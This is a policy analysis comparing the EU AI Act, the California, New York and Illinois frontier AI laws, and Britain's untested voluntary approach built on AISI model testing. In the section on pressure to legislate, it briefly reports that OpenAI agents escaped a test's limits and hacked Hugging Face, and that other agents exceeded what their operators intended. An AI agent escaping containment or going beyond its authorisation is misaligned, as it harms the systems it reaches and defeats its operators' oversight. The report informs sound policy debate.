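Britain also tended to retreat where the EU could withhold something Britain needed. British food exporters needed the EU to drop its checks, steel makers needed relief from its carbon charge, and banks and payroll firms needed data to keep flowing. In each case a British concession secured something that Britain could not provide for itself. The EU had no comparable leverage over online safety. The American government did, through tariffs, but the concessions it won over technology were small.

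How long a rule lasted depended partly on politics. Boris Johnson promised in December 2020 that Britain would "set our own standards", but by early 2026 Keir Starmer was open to closer alignment with the single market where it served the national interest (UKICE (2026)). The chemicals redesign, indefinite recognition of devices and the two treaties all came in 2026 under Labour governments that wanted better relations with Brussels, so they are not independent. But Conservative ministers had already postponed the chemical deadlines twice and abolished the deadline for the British mark on most goods. Both parties were therefore under pressure to retreat, though it was Labour that chose to do so by treaty.

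Five cases from one country cannot show how often divergence fails. They share a neighbour, a trade treaty and a set of ministers, and researchers have studied them partly because they went wrong. Including financial services, where Britain has set its own rules and is large enough to compete, would make the record look better. The online rules are also new. When the chemicals regime was as old as they are now, it had only missed its first deadline, and few people would have predicted that HSE would end up following the EU.

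Other countries may not be able to retreat in the way Britain did, either. Ignacio García Bercero, a former director in the European Commission's trade department, told the Lords inquiry that the EU offers dynamic alignment only to European countries that want to be part of the single market. A country in Asia or the Americas could still postpone its own rules or accept foreign approvals, since neither needs anyone else's consent. The fixed cost of a second approval is the part of the pattern most likely to hold elsewhere, because it does not depend on having the EU as a neighbour.

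## The AI rules a national law would depart from

In chemicals, medical devices, food and data protection, Britain knew which rulebook it was leaving, because it had just copied that rulebook into its own law. A government that writes an AI safety law today has no equally obvious rulebook to depart from. The EU has the most extensive AI law in the world, and foreign companies must follow it to sell there. But American and Chinese companies build most of the frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI. The American companies must also follow newer, much shorter laws in California, New York and Illinois.

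### Risk levels in the EU AI Act

The EU published the AI Act in July 2024, three years after the Commission proposed it. Most of it works like product safety law. It regulates an AI system according to its use, and the duties grow with the risk. The levels below follow the pyramid in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

| Level | Examples | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Harmful manipulation, social scoring | Nobody may sell or use the system |
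| High risk | Recruitment software, AI that forms part of a medical device | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and prove compliance before sale |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, AI-generated images | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | None |

Under the EU's AI Act, a system can count as high-risk if it is a product that already needs outside testing, or a safety component of one. It can also count if its use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, education and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to show that it meets the requirements and put the CE mark on it. Providers make this assessment themselves for most listed uses. Of these, only biometric systems may need an assessment by an outside body.

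The Commission estimates that compliance will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). At a 10% margin, a firm would need roughly €240,000 to €400,000 of sales to cover that in a year. Many products could earn this across the whole EU. If a smaller state demanded a second assessment at a similar price, it would probably lose the specialised products first, as Defra feared with chemicals.

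### Duties on general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal had no chapter on models such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. The European Parliament and the member states added one. All developers of these models must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The 2024 text presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

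A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code can show compliance by following it, while others have to do so another way.

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation, and no leading Chinese developer is on the list. Meta did sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, along with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to CADE's *EU transparency code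 for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, an official technical specification for meeting an EU law. Authorities must presume that a company following such a standard complies with the law, but the code does not create that presumption. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

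The Act applies to any company that places AI on the EU market, wherever it is based, so a British developer with customers in Dublin has to comply. Non-EU developers of general-purpose models must also appoint a representative in the EU.

### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July, changed the Act's timetable. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the Act's largest set of rules, those for high-risk systems, was due to start applying.

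| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Not in the 2024 Act | 2 December 2026 |
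| High-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on sale when the high-risk rules begin will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities will have to comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Several member states were also slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

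The delay resembles that of UK REACH, where ministers kept postponing a duty because the system behind it was not finished. A country that had copied the Act's original dates would now be imposing high-risk rules on its own firms more than a year before their EU competitors had to follow them. The amendments also took most AI in machinery out of the Act's direct scope and left it to machinery law. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that it can trim the AI Act's duties there. Medical devices are among the products for which duties could be reduced.

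The Act's duties on general-purpose models kept their original start dates, so the part of the Act most relevant to a national law on frontier AI safety is already in force.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

The highest fine under the Act, for prohibited practices, is €35m or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, the maximum is €15m or 3% of turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For large companies, the higher of the two amounts applies in both cases. A developer with a turnover of €20bn could therefore be fined up to €600m for breaching the model rules.

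The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but dates them to 1 September.

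The Commission spoke more sharply after OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, caused a series of security incidents in the summer. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that it had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

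*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners urge EU leaders to be ready to move from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The campaigners also argue that the EU needs the capacity to check developers' own declarations, because the most demanding duties depend on them. Enforcement began only four months ago, so it is too early to know whether the Commission would use its strongest powers against an American company.

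### Three American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. The law does not regulate everyday uses such as recruitment software, and developers do not need approval before release.

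New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, but California enacted its own law before the bill reached Governor Kathy Hochul. She reportedly threatened to replace the bill's whole text with California's or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. She signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

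New York rewrote much of the RAISE Act. The original bill identified large developers by how much they spent on computing, while the final version uses California's $500m revenue test. The rewrite also reduced the penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way.

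The remaining differences concern reporting deadlines and supervision. A developer must report an incident to New York within 72 hours. The state is also creating an office in its financial regulator with the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office may accept federal rules as an alternative for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk.

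Illinois's SB 315 largely follows California's and New York's laws but adds a requirement that neither has. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers will have to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Same as California's | Required from 2028 |
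| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent | 72 hours | Reports required |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

A developer that operates nationwide will probably follow the strictest version of each duty. If it must send New York an incident report within three days, it gains little by waiting another twelve days to send one to California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together have created a de facto national standard.

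Illinois has fewer than 13 million people, which makes it a useful comparison for a mid-sized country. It copied rules that developers already had to follow and added one of its own, which they can meet with one audit a year. But Illinois has the advantage of being in the developers' home market, and no developer has yet had to commission an audit under the law. The penalties are also light compared with the EU's, with a maximum of $1m for a first violation in New York.

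Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, although members had proposed several by early December 2026. One bill, from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would create an AI Safety Board and set fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

### Why researchers expected the EU's rules to spread

Two years before the AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of it would spread beyond the EU. They built on Anu Bradford's theory but split a company's choice into two steps. The company first decides whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell the EU version everywhere or keep a separate version for other markets.

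The factors that push a company towards a single version are largely the ones Bradford describes. They include how customers react when a compliant product costs a little more or does a little less, and how much a second version costs to maintain.

Leaving aside the cost of other countries' rules, the second decision comes down to a simple comparison. The company sells the EU version everywhere if

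*D > L + C*

where *D* is the cost of maintaining a second version, *L* is the profit it would lose elsewhere because some customers like the EU version less, and *C* is the extra running cost of compliance on sales outside the EU.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the EU requires a label on AI-generated images. Software that shows the label only to European users would cost a company €50,000, while showing it worldwide would lose €1m in profit, so the company will label images only in Europe. Now suppose that compliance means changing how the company trains a model. A second training run would cost €100m, while selling the safer model everywhere would lose €10m in profit, so the company will train only the safer model and sell it everywhere.

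Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected the strongest effect where compliance changes a product early in its development. They thought an effect was likely for high-risk systems sold by multinationals, such as medical devices, and for some of the general-purpose models that companies might build into such systems. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where products already differ by country.

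They also described four ways in which other governments might copy EU rules into law. Governments might follow the EU because they admired its rules, or adopt them through international bodies such as the global standards organisation ISO. Multinationals that already complied might lobby for the same rules at home, as Bradford had argued. The EU could also use trade conditions to press governments to copy its rules, though the AI Act gave it little means of doing so. They doubted the American federal government would follow but thought states, California above all, might.

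### What developers have done since

Most of this forecast is still untested, because it concerned high-risk systems and the EU has postponed its rules for them until the end of 2027. The evidence so far comes from general-purpose models.

The leading American developers have signed the code of practice, which may be evidence of its worldwide influence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a researcher who argues that the code would become a worldwide minimum for the companies that signed it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is expensive. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before the code existed, so they would probably have done some of what they now do under it anyway.

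Schwab and colleagues also set out the contrary view. To comply with the GDPR, firms had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker set for other countries. But an AI company can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full documentation and others whatever their own law requires. In the formula, *D* is close to zero for documents.

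*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) weakly supports the second view. It found that developers' privacy policies still use the GDPR's vocabulary, but that only Mistral, an EU company, refers to the AI Act, in a supplementary document. The support is weak because companies would not naturally describe their work on catastrophic risk in a privacy policy, and the Act's duties on models were only months old.

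A smaller state can read the safety frameworks that companies publish for California for free. But it would need its own legal power or an agreement to see companies' confidential answers to the AI Office or incident reports to New York. The MHRA is in the same position with the EU's files on medical devices.

Companies can also restrict what a product does only in the countries that require it. After the scandal over sexualised images from Grok, X blocked some requests only in countries where the results were illegal. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make such images took effect on 2 December, and companies could respond to it in the same way.

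### What other governments have done

Schwab and colleagues read the legal texts and policies of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, with no frontier developer of their own. They looked for rules in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas. But only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

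The same study found that prohibitions restrict uses of AI nearly four times as often as they restrict what a system can do. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models can act on what they find. Counting provisions gives strong and weak ones equal weight, so the totals matter less than the lack of an evaluation duty. Governments have adopted much of the vocabulary found in the EU's law, but their rules are much weaker.

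This could still change. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) likens the AI Act's influence on developing countries to the GDPR's, but also cites critics who think EU models suit those countries badly. Brazil and Chile are drafting laws, while Kenya and Nigeria are working on duties for AI providers that are among the most demanding in the study by Schwab and colleagues. South Korea, Japan, Canada and Switzerland have each chosen differently.

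Siegmann and Anderljung were half right about the United States. States did legislate before Congress, with California in the lead. But California's SB 53 depends on the concepts of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", neither of which has a direct counterpart in the EU's law, and New York and Illinois then copied California. Siegmann and Anderljung had raised the possibility of a "California effect" on federal rules, but so far the effect has been on other states.

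They also thought that American rules were unlikely to be stricter than the EU's. That remains true overall, but Illinois will require an annual independent audit of model developers, which the AI Act does not. The EU has also weakened one of the conditions for its influence by delaying and cutting back its high-risk rules.

### Having the law and having the models

The EU's dominance comes from its market and its regulators. A company that wants European customers has to accept European rules, and the EU AI Act covers many more uses of AI than any American state law.

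The United States and China have a different kind of dominance. Most developers of frontier models are based there, so the two countries can regulate how a company trains a model and uses it internally, before it sells anything. Illinois, for instance, will require developers' frameworks to cover the risks of using frontier models inside the company. Schwab and colleagues write that other governments must deal with models built by companies they "cannot license or tax". France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but the study estimates that neither company has trained a model above California's 10²⁶ threshold.

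A developer can also keep a model out of a market, and its home government might order it to. Google's Bard and Meta's AI assistant both reached the EU months after Britain, while the companies worked through data protection rules. The EU's strongest sanction, removing a model from sale, would also leave Europeans without it. A smaller market brings in less revenue, so it is easier to leave out. The threat of withholding is weaker for models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot take back copies that people already have.

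China's rules have probably had little direct influence on developers elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that many companies already make separate products for the Chinese market, and that Chinese firms operating abroad tend to make separate products for foreign markets. China therefore influences a country's AI law mainly through the models that Chinese companies offer there.

So AI only partly has a dominant rulebook. For recruitment software, medical AI and other high-risk uses, the EU's rulebook is the only comprehensive candidate, and companies will not have to follow most of it until December 2027 or later. For frontier models, the EU and the American states already ask for several of the same things: a risk assessment, a safety framework and reports of serious incidents. A national law that did the same would mostly reuse work that the large developers already do, provided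 it accepted the same documents. A law that required a separate test before release, or a change to the model itself, would go further, since none of the American state laws requires either.

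## Britain's frontier AI policy: testing without a statute

Britain has no law on frontier AI, but a government body tests the most advanced models with their developers' consent. Since 2024, ministers have put off deciding whether to give that arrangement legal force. The question became urgent in autumn 2026, after a summer in which AI agents repeatedly did things their operators had not intended. A Commons committee listed ten gaps it wanted the government to fill. The business secretary replied that Britain might lose access to the models if it passed a law.

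### A bill that never appeared

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper that gave existing regulators five principles to apply to AI and rejected creating a new regulator, according to RPC's *Part 1* (2026), a guide to British AI rules. That November Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and the EU signed its declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Sunak also founded the AI Safety Institute, which the Labour government renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

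Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to bring in binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The planned bill would have turned those companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties. Ministers expected to publish it in late 2024 but held it back, apparently to stay close to the American government's lighter approach. RPC found in June 2026 that they had still not released a draft. A private member's bill to create an AI Authority went no further than its first reading in the House of Lords.

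The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out 37 bills, contained no plan to regulate AI further. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies the Regulating for Growth Bill, which gives a legal basis to sandboxes, as the nearest thing to an AI measure. In a sandbox, a regulator temporarily relaxes rules so that a company can test a new product in real conditions under supervision. Sandboxes may help a firm with an unusual medical or financial tool, but they place no duty on frontier model developers.

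Ministers have been more willing to legislate against particular uses of AI. The Crime and Policing Act, passed in April 2026, makes it an offence to make or supply a tool designed to produce child abuse images or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI chatbots and requires them to report on their progress by the end of December. The EU's new ban on such image generators is similar but was developed independently. Neither rule much threatens access to mainstream models, since no leading developer makes its money from such tools.

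Critics found this approach too piecemeal. In a Lords debate in June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as calling the government's approach "chronically insufficient". The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the existing law as patchy and confused, with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. The committee focused mostly on present harms, such as software that profiles prisoners or flags workers for discipline. It also objected that developers can pass legal responsibility on to the smaller organisations that use their systems.

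### How AISI gets to see a model

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. A developer gives them access to a model, often before its launch, and they measure what it can do in dangerous areas such as hacking and try to get past its safeguards. They pass their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix in the model and when to release it. AISI cannot demand a model, delay a launch or impose a fine.

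The tests have given ministers information they could not easily have got elsewhere. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited AISI's finding that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or more than fivefold growth a year. The newest models were well ahead of that trend. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by December two OpenAI tools had broken AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours.

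Developers have reasons to cooperate. Their models are tested by experts who can draw on the security services' knowledge of real threats, and a government that understands a model is less likely to overreact to it. But developers can stop cooperating, and Politico reported in April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, that most of the leading companies had still not given the institute access to their models before release.

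Access was still not secure in 2026. On 12 October Narayan told MPs, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that ministers had spent the past few weeks working with developers and the American government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before their release. He confirmed that AISI's scientists were testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not explain why access had been in doubt, but his account shows that the American government has some say over it.

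### The pressure to legislate

Incidents involving AI agents changed the debate. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Narayan told Parliament that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported cases over the summer in which agents went beyond what their operators intended, as had AISI, the government body whose specialist staff test these companies.

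In a letter on 4 September, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what developers had to report after such an incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In a separate reply to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) said only that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

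Soon afterwards, at Labour's party conference, Narayan said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is not the same as a ban. Copyright law also doesn't stop a company from training a model in Texas and selling access to it in Britain.

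On 12 October the government announced a set of security measures. The largest extended two pilot programmes in which officials had used AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in the code of 18 departments. Officials would also plan how to respond when an agent causes serious harm, and look at ways to check developers' claims about how they build and run their systems. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control, and said, "We will legislate wherever necessary."

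Most of these measures strengthen the government's own defences and impose no requirements on developers. The exception was a promise to consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, could address AI.

### A clause with a long reach

The bill as introduced was about essential services such as hospitals, power and drinking water. It brings data centres and companies that run other firms' IT into the cyber security rules, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment. Its official purpose, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is to let the government learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Ministers would set the details through secondary legislation after consulting industry.

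In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly. She argues that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. On her reading, if a British power company used an AI model, or built something on a model that anyone can download, the developer could count as a critical supplier and fall within the bill.

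The two descriptions are compatible. A clause can be intended for investigating incidents and still allow much more, because regulations not yet written would settle who is covered and what they must do. Smith's complaint about scrutiny is fair on this point, since the government introduced the clause at the last stage at which the Lords could make substantial amendments, and she expected a single day of debate, on 26 October.

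Britain would have trouble enforcing such a power against a company with no British assets, as Ofcom has found with its fines. Another set of amendments to the same bill would work through companies that are in Britain. In August the government proposed letting ministers order firms in critical sectors, on national security grounds, to stop buying from a particular supplier or to remove its products. A Chinese developer that might ignore a British fine could do little about an order that every British water company stop using its model. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order.

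Parliament had not passed the bill by 30 November, when the government promised another amendment, for a review of whether the rules should also cover government services. The bill would give ministers power over AI that essential services depend on. It would not clearly cover a chatbot that millions of people use at home, and it would not require anyone to test a model before release.

### Ten gaps and five remedies

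The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Five weeks later it published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689, 2026). The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

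The committee praised AISI but found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a risk. It wants ministers, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. The table below lists the ten gaps it identified, each next to the closest rule in the EU or an American state.

| What the committee found missing or too weak in Britain | Closest rule elsewhere |
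|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and of acceptable risk | California and New York define catastrophic risk |
| A legal right for government to examine models | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models |
| Independent checks on developers' safety claims | Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 |
| Controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Illinois will require safety frameworks to cover internal use |
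| Evidence of safety before release | The EU makes developers test the most advanced models |
| Compulsory incident reports | The EU, California, New York and Illinois have all legislated for these |
| A power to restrict or halt a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall models |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | The EU's risk duties cover the most advanced open models too |
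| Liability and redress | New EU product liability rules cover software |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California protects some employees of frontier developers |

Large developers already follow, or soon will, foreign laws that at least partly address each gap. Britain could therefore fill several gaps at little extra cost to developers by accepting the same incident reports and safety frameworks. It would be harder to add a right to examine models, a requirement for evidence before release and a power to halt a model. The EU has versions of all three, but no American state has given its officials the power to hold back a release, so these demands are the most likely to provoke a developer or the American government.

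The committee thinks no single law will be enough and recommends combining five approaches. Targeted rules would deal with known risks, and a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm would cover unforeseen ones. People would gain digital rights, including remedies when AI harms them. Deliberate misuse of a model would become a crime, as it already is for abuse images, and Britain would seek an international convention on AI safety. The committee also wants ministers to explain how the existing, proposed and new laws would fit together.

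The committee's economic case is that people and businesses will adopt AI widely only if they trust it. It cites estimates from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. The top of that range is worth about £38bn in the first year. These figures cover the possible gain from adopting AI, but the committee does not estimate how much adoption depends on safety law. A business may hesitate to use an AI tool because of its price or its mistakes, and a frontier safety law would not change either of those.

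The committee's report came out a month after the government tabled the AI clause in the cyber bill, and it still listed legal access to models and compulsory incident reporting as gaps. Byrne's committee evidently does not think a power over suppliers to essential services is a substitute for these.

### Would a law cost Britain the models?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the government's answer on 6 December. He told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". No country could pass such a law alone, he said, when much of the race was between the United States and China. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. According to a Guardian report that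 Constantin cites, officials have the narrower fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator. Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds is right that a British law could not remove the risks. HC 689 acknowledges that American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Nothing Parliament passes would stop a company from training a dangerous model in California, or a criminal abroad from using one against a British hospital. That is why the committee also wants a convention. But a law that only required developers to tell the British government about serious incidents would leave ministers better informed than they are now.

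His argument is weaker if he means that Britain has nobody to regulate. Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, is American-owned but has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices there. All three have staff and assets that a British court can reach, unlike most of the small sites that ignored Ofcom.

The best available figures on access to AI models come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. Smith cites its finding that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. If a British law raised the British rate to the EU's, developers would delay or withhold four more releases in every hundred. That would be a real loss, but much smaller than losing access to frontier AI.

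The comparison has limits. The EU's figure reflects data protection and competition rules as well as the AI Act, and Britain's figure was 7% even though it had no AI law. Britain is also a smaller market, with about 3% of the world economy, so a developer could more easily delay releasing models there. A duty to let officials test a model before its release would go beyond what the EU demands, so Britain's figure could exceed the EU's 11%. The figures also count a minor update the same as the year's best model.

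Even a short delay could matter in cyber security. Smith cites a flaw that researchers found in October, with the help of OpenAI's tools, in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. If British security teams got such tools a month after everyone else, attackers could have them first. This is the best argument for Reynolds's caution, but it hardly applies to a law that required reports after a release instead of delaying it.

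The record of other technology laws mostly supports Byrne. Large platforms accepted the Online Safety Act, and firms that objected to a rule generally held back a feature or launched late. The leading American developers have also stayed in the EU under the AI Act. The fixed cost of a second approval should matter less to companies of this size. If a British test cost a developer a hypothetical £5m in staff time, the developer would need £50m of British sales to cover it at a 10% margin. The developer would probably worry more about weeks of delay than about the cost, since a rival may overtake its model within months.

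Byrne's argument assumes that the developer sells something in Britain. Parliament can attach conditions to a hosted service that charges British customers, because a developer that refused them would lose that revenue. It has no such leverage over a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories, or one that people in Britain can download from a foreign website. HC 689 lists both among its ten gaps, and notes that Chinese developers increasingly release downloadable models, which are hard to control after release.

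A statute could also reduce AISI's early access to models, a risk that is harder to measure than the late arrival of products. A developer may speak freely to a testing body that has no power over it. If the same findings could lead to a fine or a ban, the developer's lawyers would probably want to approve every document, and AISI might see a model only when the law required it. This concern would be much weaker if the regulator were a separate body with no right to AISI's confidential results.

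Supporters of a law can cite the same facts in its favour. Ministers had to spend weeks in the autumn protecting AISI's access even though there was no British law for anyone to object to. A legal right of access would at least make AISI less dependent on goodwill, though Britain could enforce it only by blocking the model's sale, possibly months after AISI wanted to see it.

No developer is publicly known to have threatened to withhold a model over a British testing law. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told senior MPs on 30 November that he had spoken to leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in that world thought "intervention is needed", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). His account is second-hand, and a company may want rules that bind all its competitors without wanting a separate British one. Byrne also pointed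 out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's published work on the company, so support for openness has limits.

The American government has been clearer about foreign regulation in general than about AI testing. In February 2025 the vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. President Trump has since threatened tariffs over Britain's digital services tax. Washington could apply the same pressure to an AI law, and the ministers who worked to keep AISI's access presumably know more about this than they have published. But Burnham credited Trump with the word "guardrails", and the federal government has not yet stopped three American states from legislating on AI.

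The government's conduct also weakens Reynolds's argument. Seven weeks before his interview, it had proposed a power to inspect and test foreign developers through the cyber bill. If any legal duty were likely to drive developers away, that clause would risk doing so too. Ministers might answer that the clause is limited to essential services, but then the disagreement is over which duties a law should contain, and much of HC 689 would remain defensible.

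### British firms, Northern Ireland and the EU's AI Act

Many British firms will have to follow the EU AI Act whatever Parliament decides. The Act covers firms that sell AI in the EU and some that do not. If a recruitment agency in Leeds uses software to rank candidates for an employer in Dublin, the Act can apply because someone in the EU uses the result. From December 2027, when the rules for sensitive uses begin, the agency and its software supplier would both have duties under the Act, while a similar agency with only British clients would have none.

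The AI Act as a whole does not apply automatically in Northern Ireland, so a Belfast software firm is in much the same position as one in Leeds. Under the Windsor Framework the region follows a list of EU laws, and the Act, which dates from 2024, was not on it. A new EU law that neither amends nor replaces a listed one applies there only if Britain and the EU agree to add it. If they cannot agree, the EU may take measures in response.

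Parts of the AI Act can still arrive indirectly, because Northern Ireland follows the listed laws as the EU amends or replaces them. This is most likely to happen with machinery. The July 2026 amendments, which were meant to simplify the rules, moved most AI in machinery out of the AI Act but allowed the Commission to write AI safety requirements into EU machinery law, which Northern Ireland follows. Unless the Assembly uses the Stormont Brake, a factory robot sold in Belfast may eventually have to meet EU requirements for its AI that a robot sold in Liverpool does not. Most manufacturers would build the robot to the EU version anyway, since Great Britain accepts the CE mark on machinery.

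Technology ministers do not want the rest of Britain to follow the EU's AI rules. In April 2026 the press learned of the plan behind the European Partnership Bill. *UK Tech Ministers Opposing Government Plans to Align with EU AI Rules* (Chandler, 2026) reports that sources in the technology department told the Financial Times they feared Britain would end up with those rules. One said that the "more laissez-faire approach" had attracted investment, and that the United States had offered investment in return for the same approach. The sources also worried that alignment would prevent Britain from making exceptions for American firms in its digital services tax.

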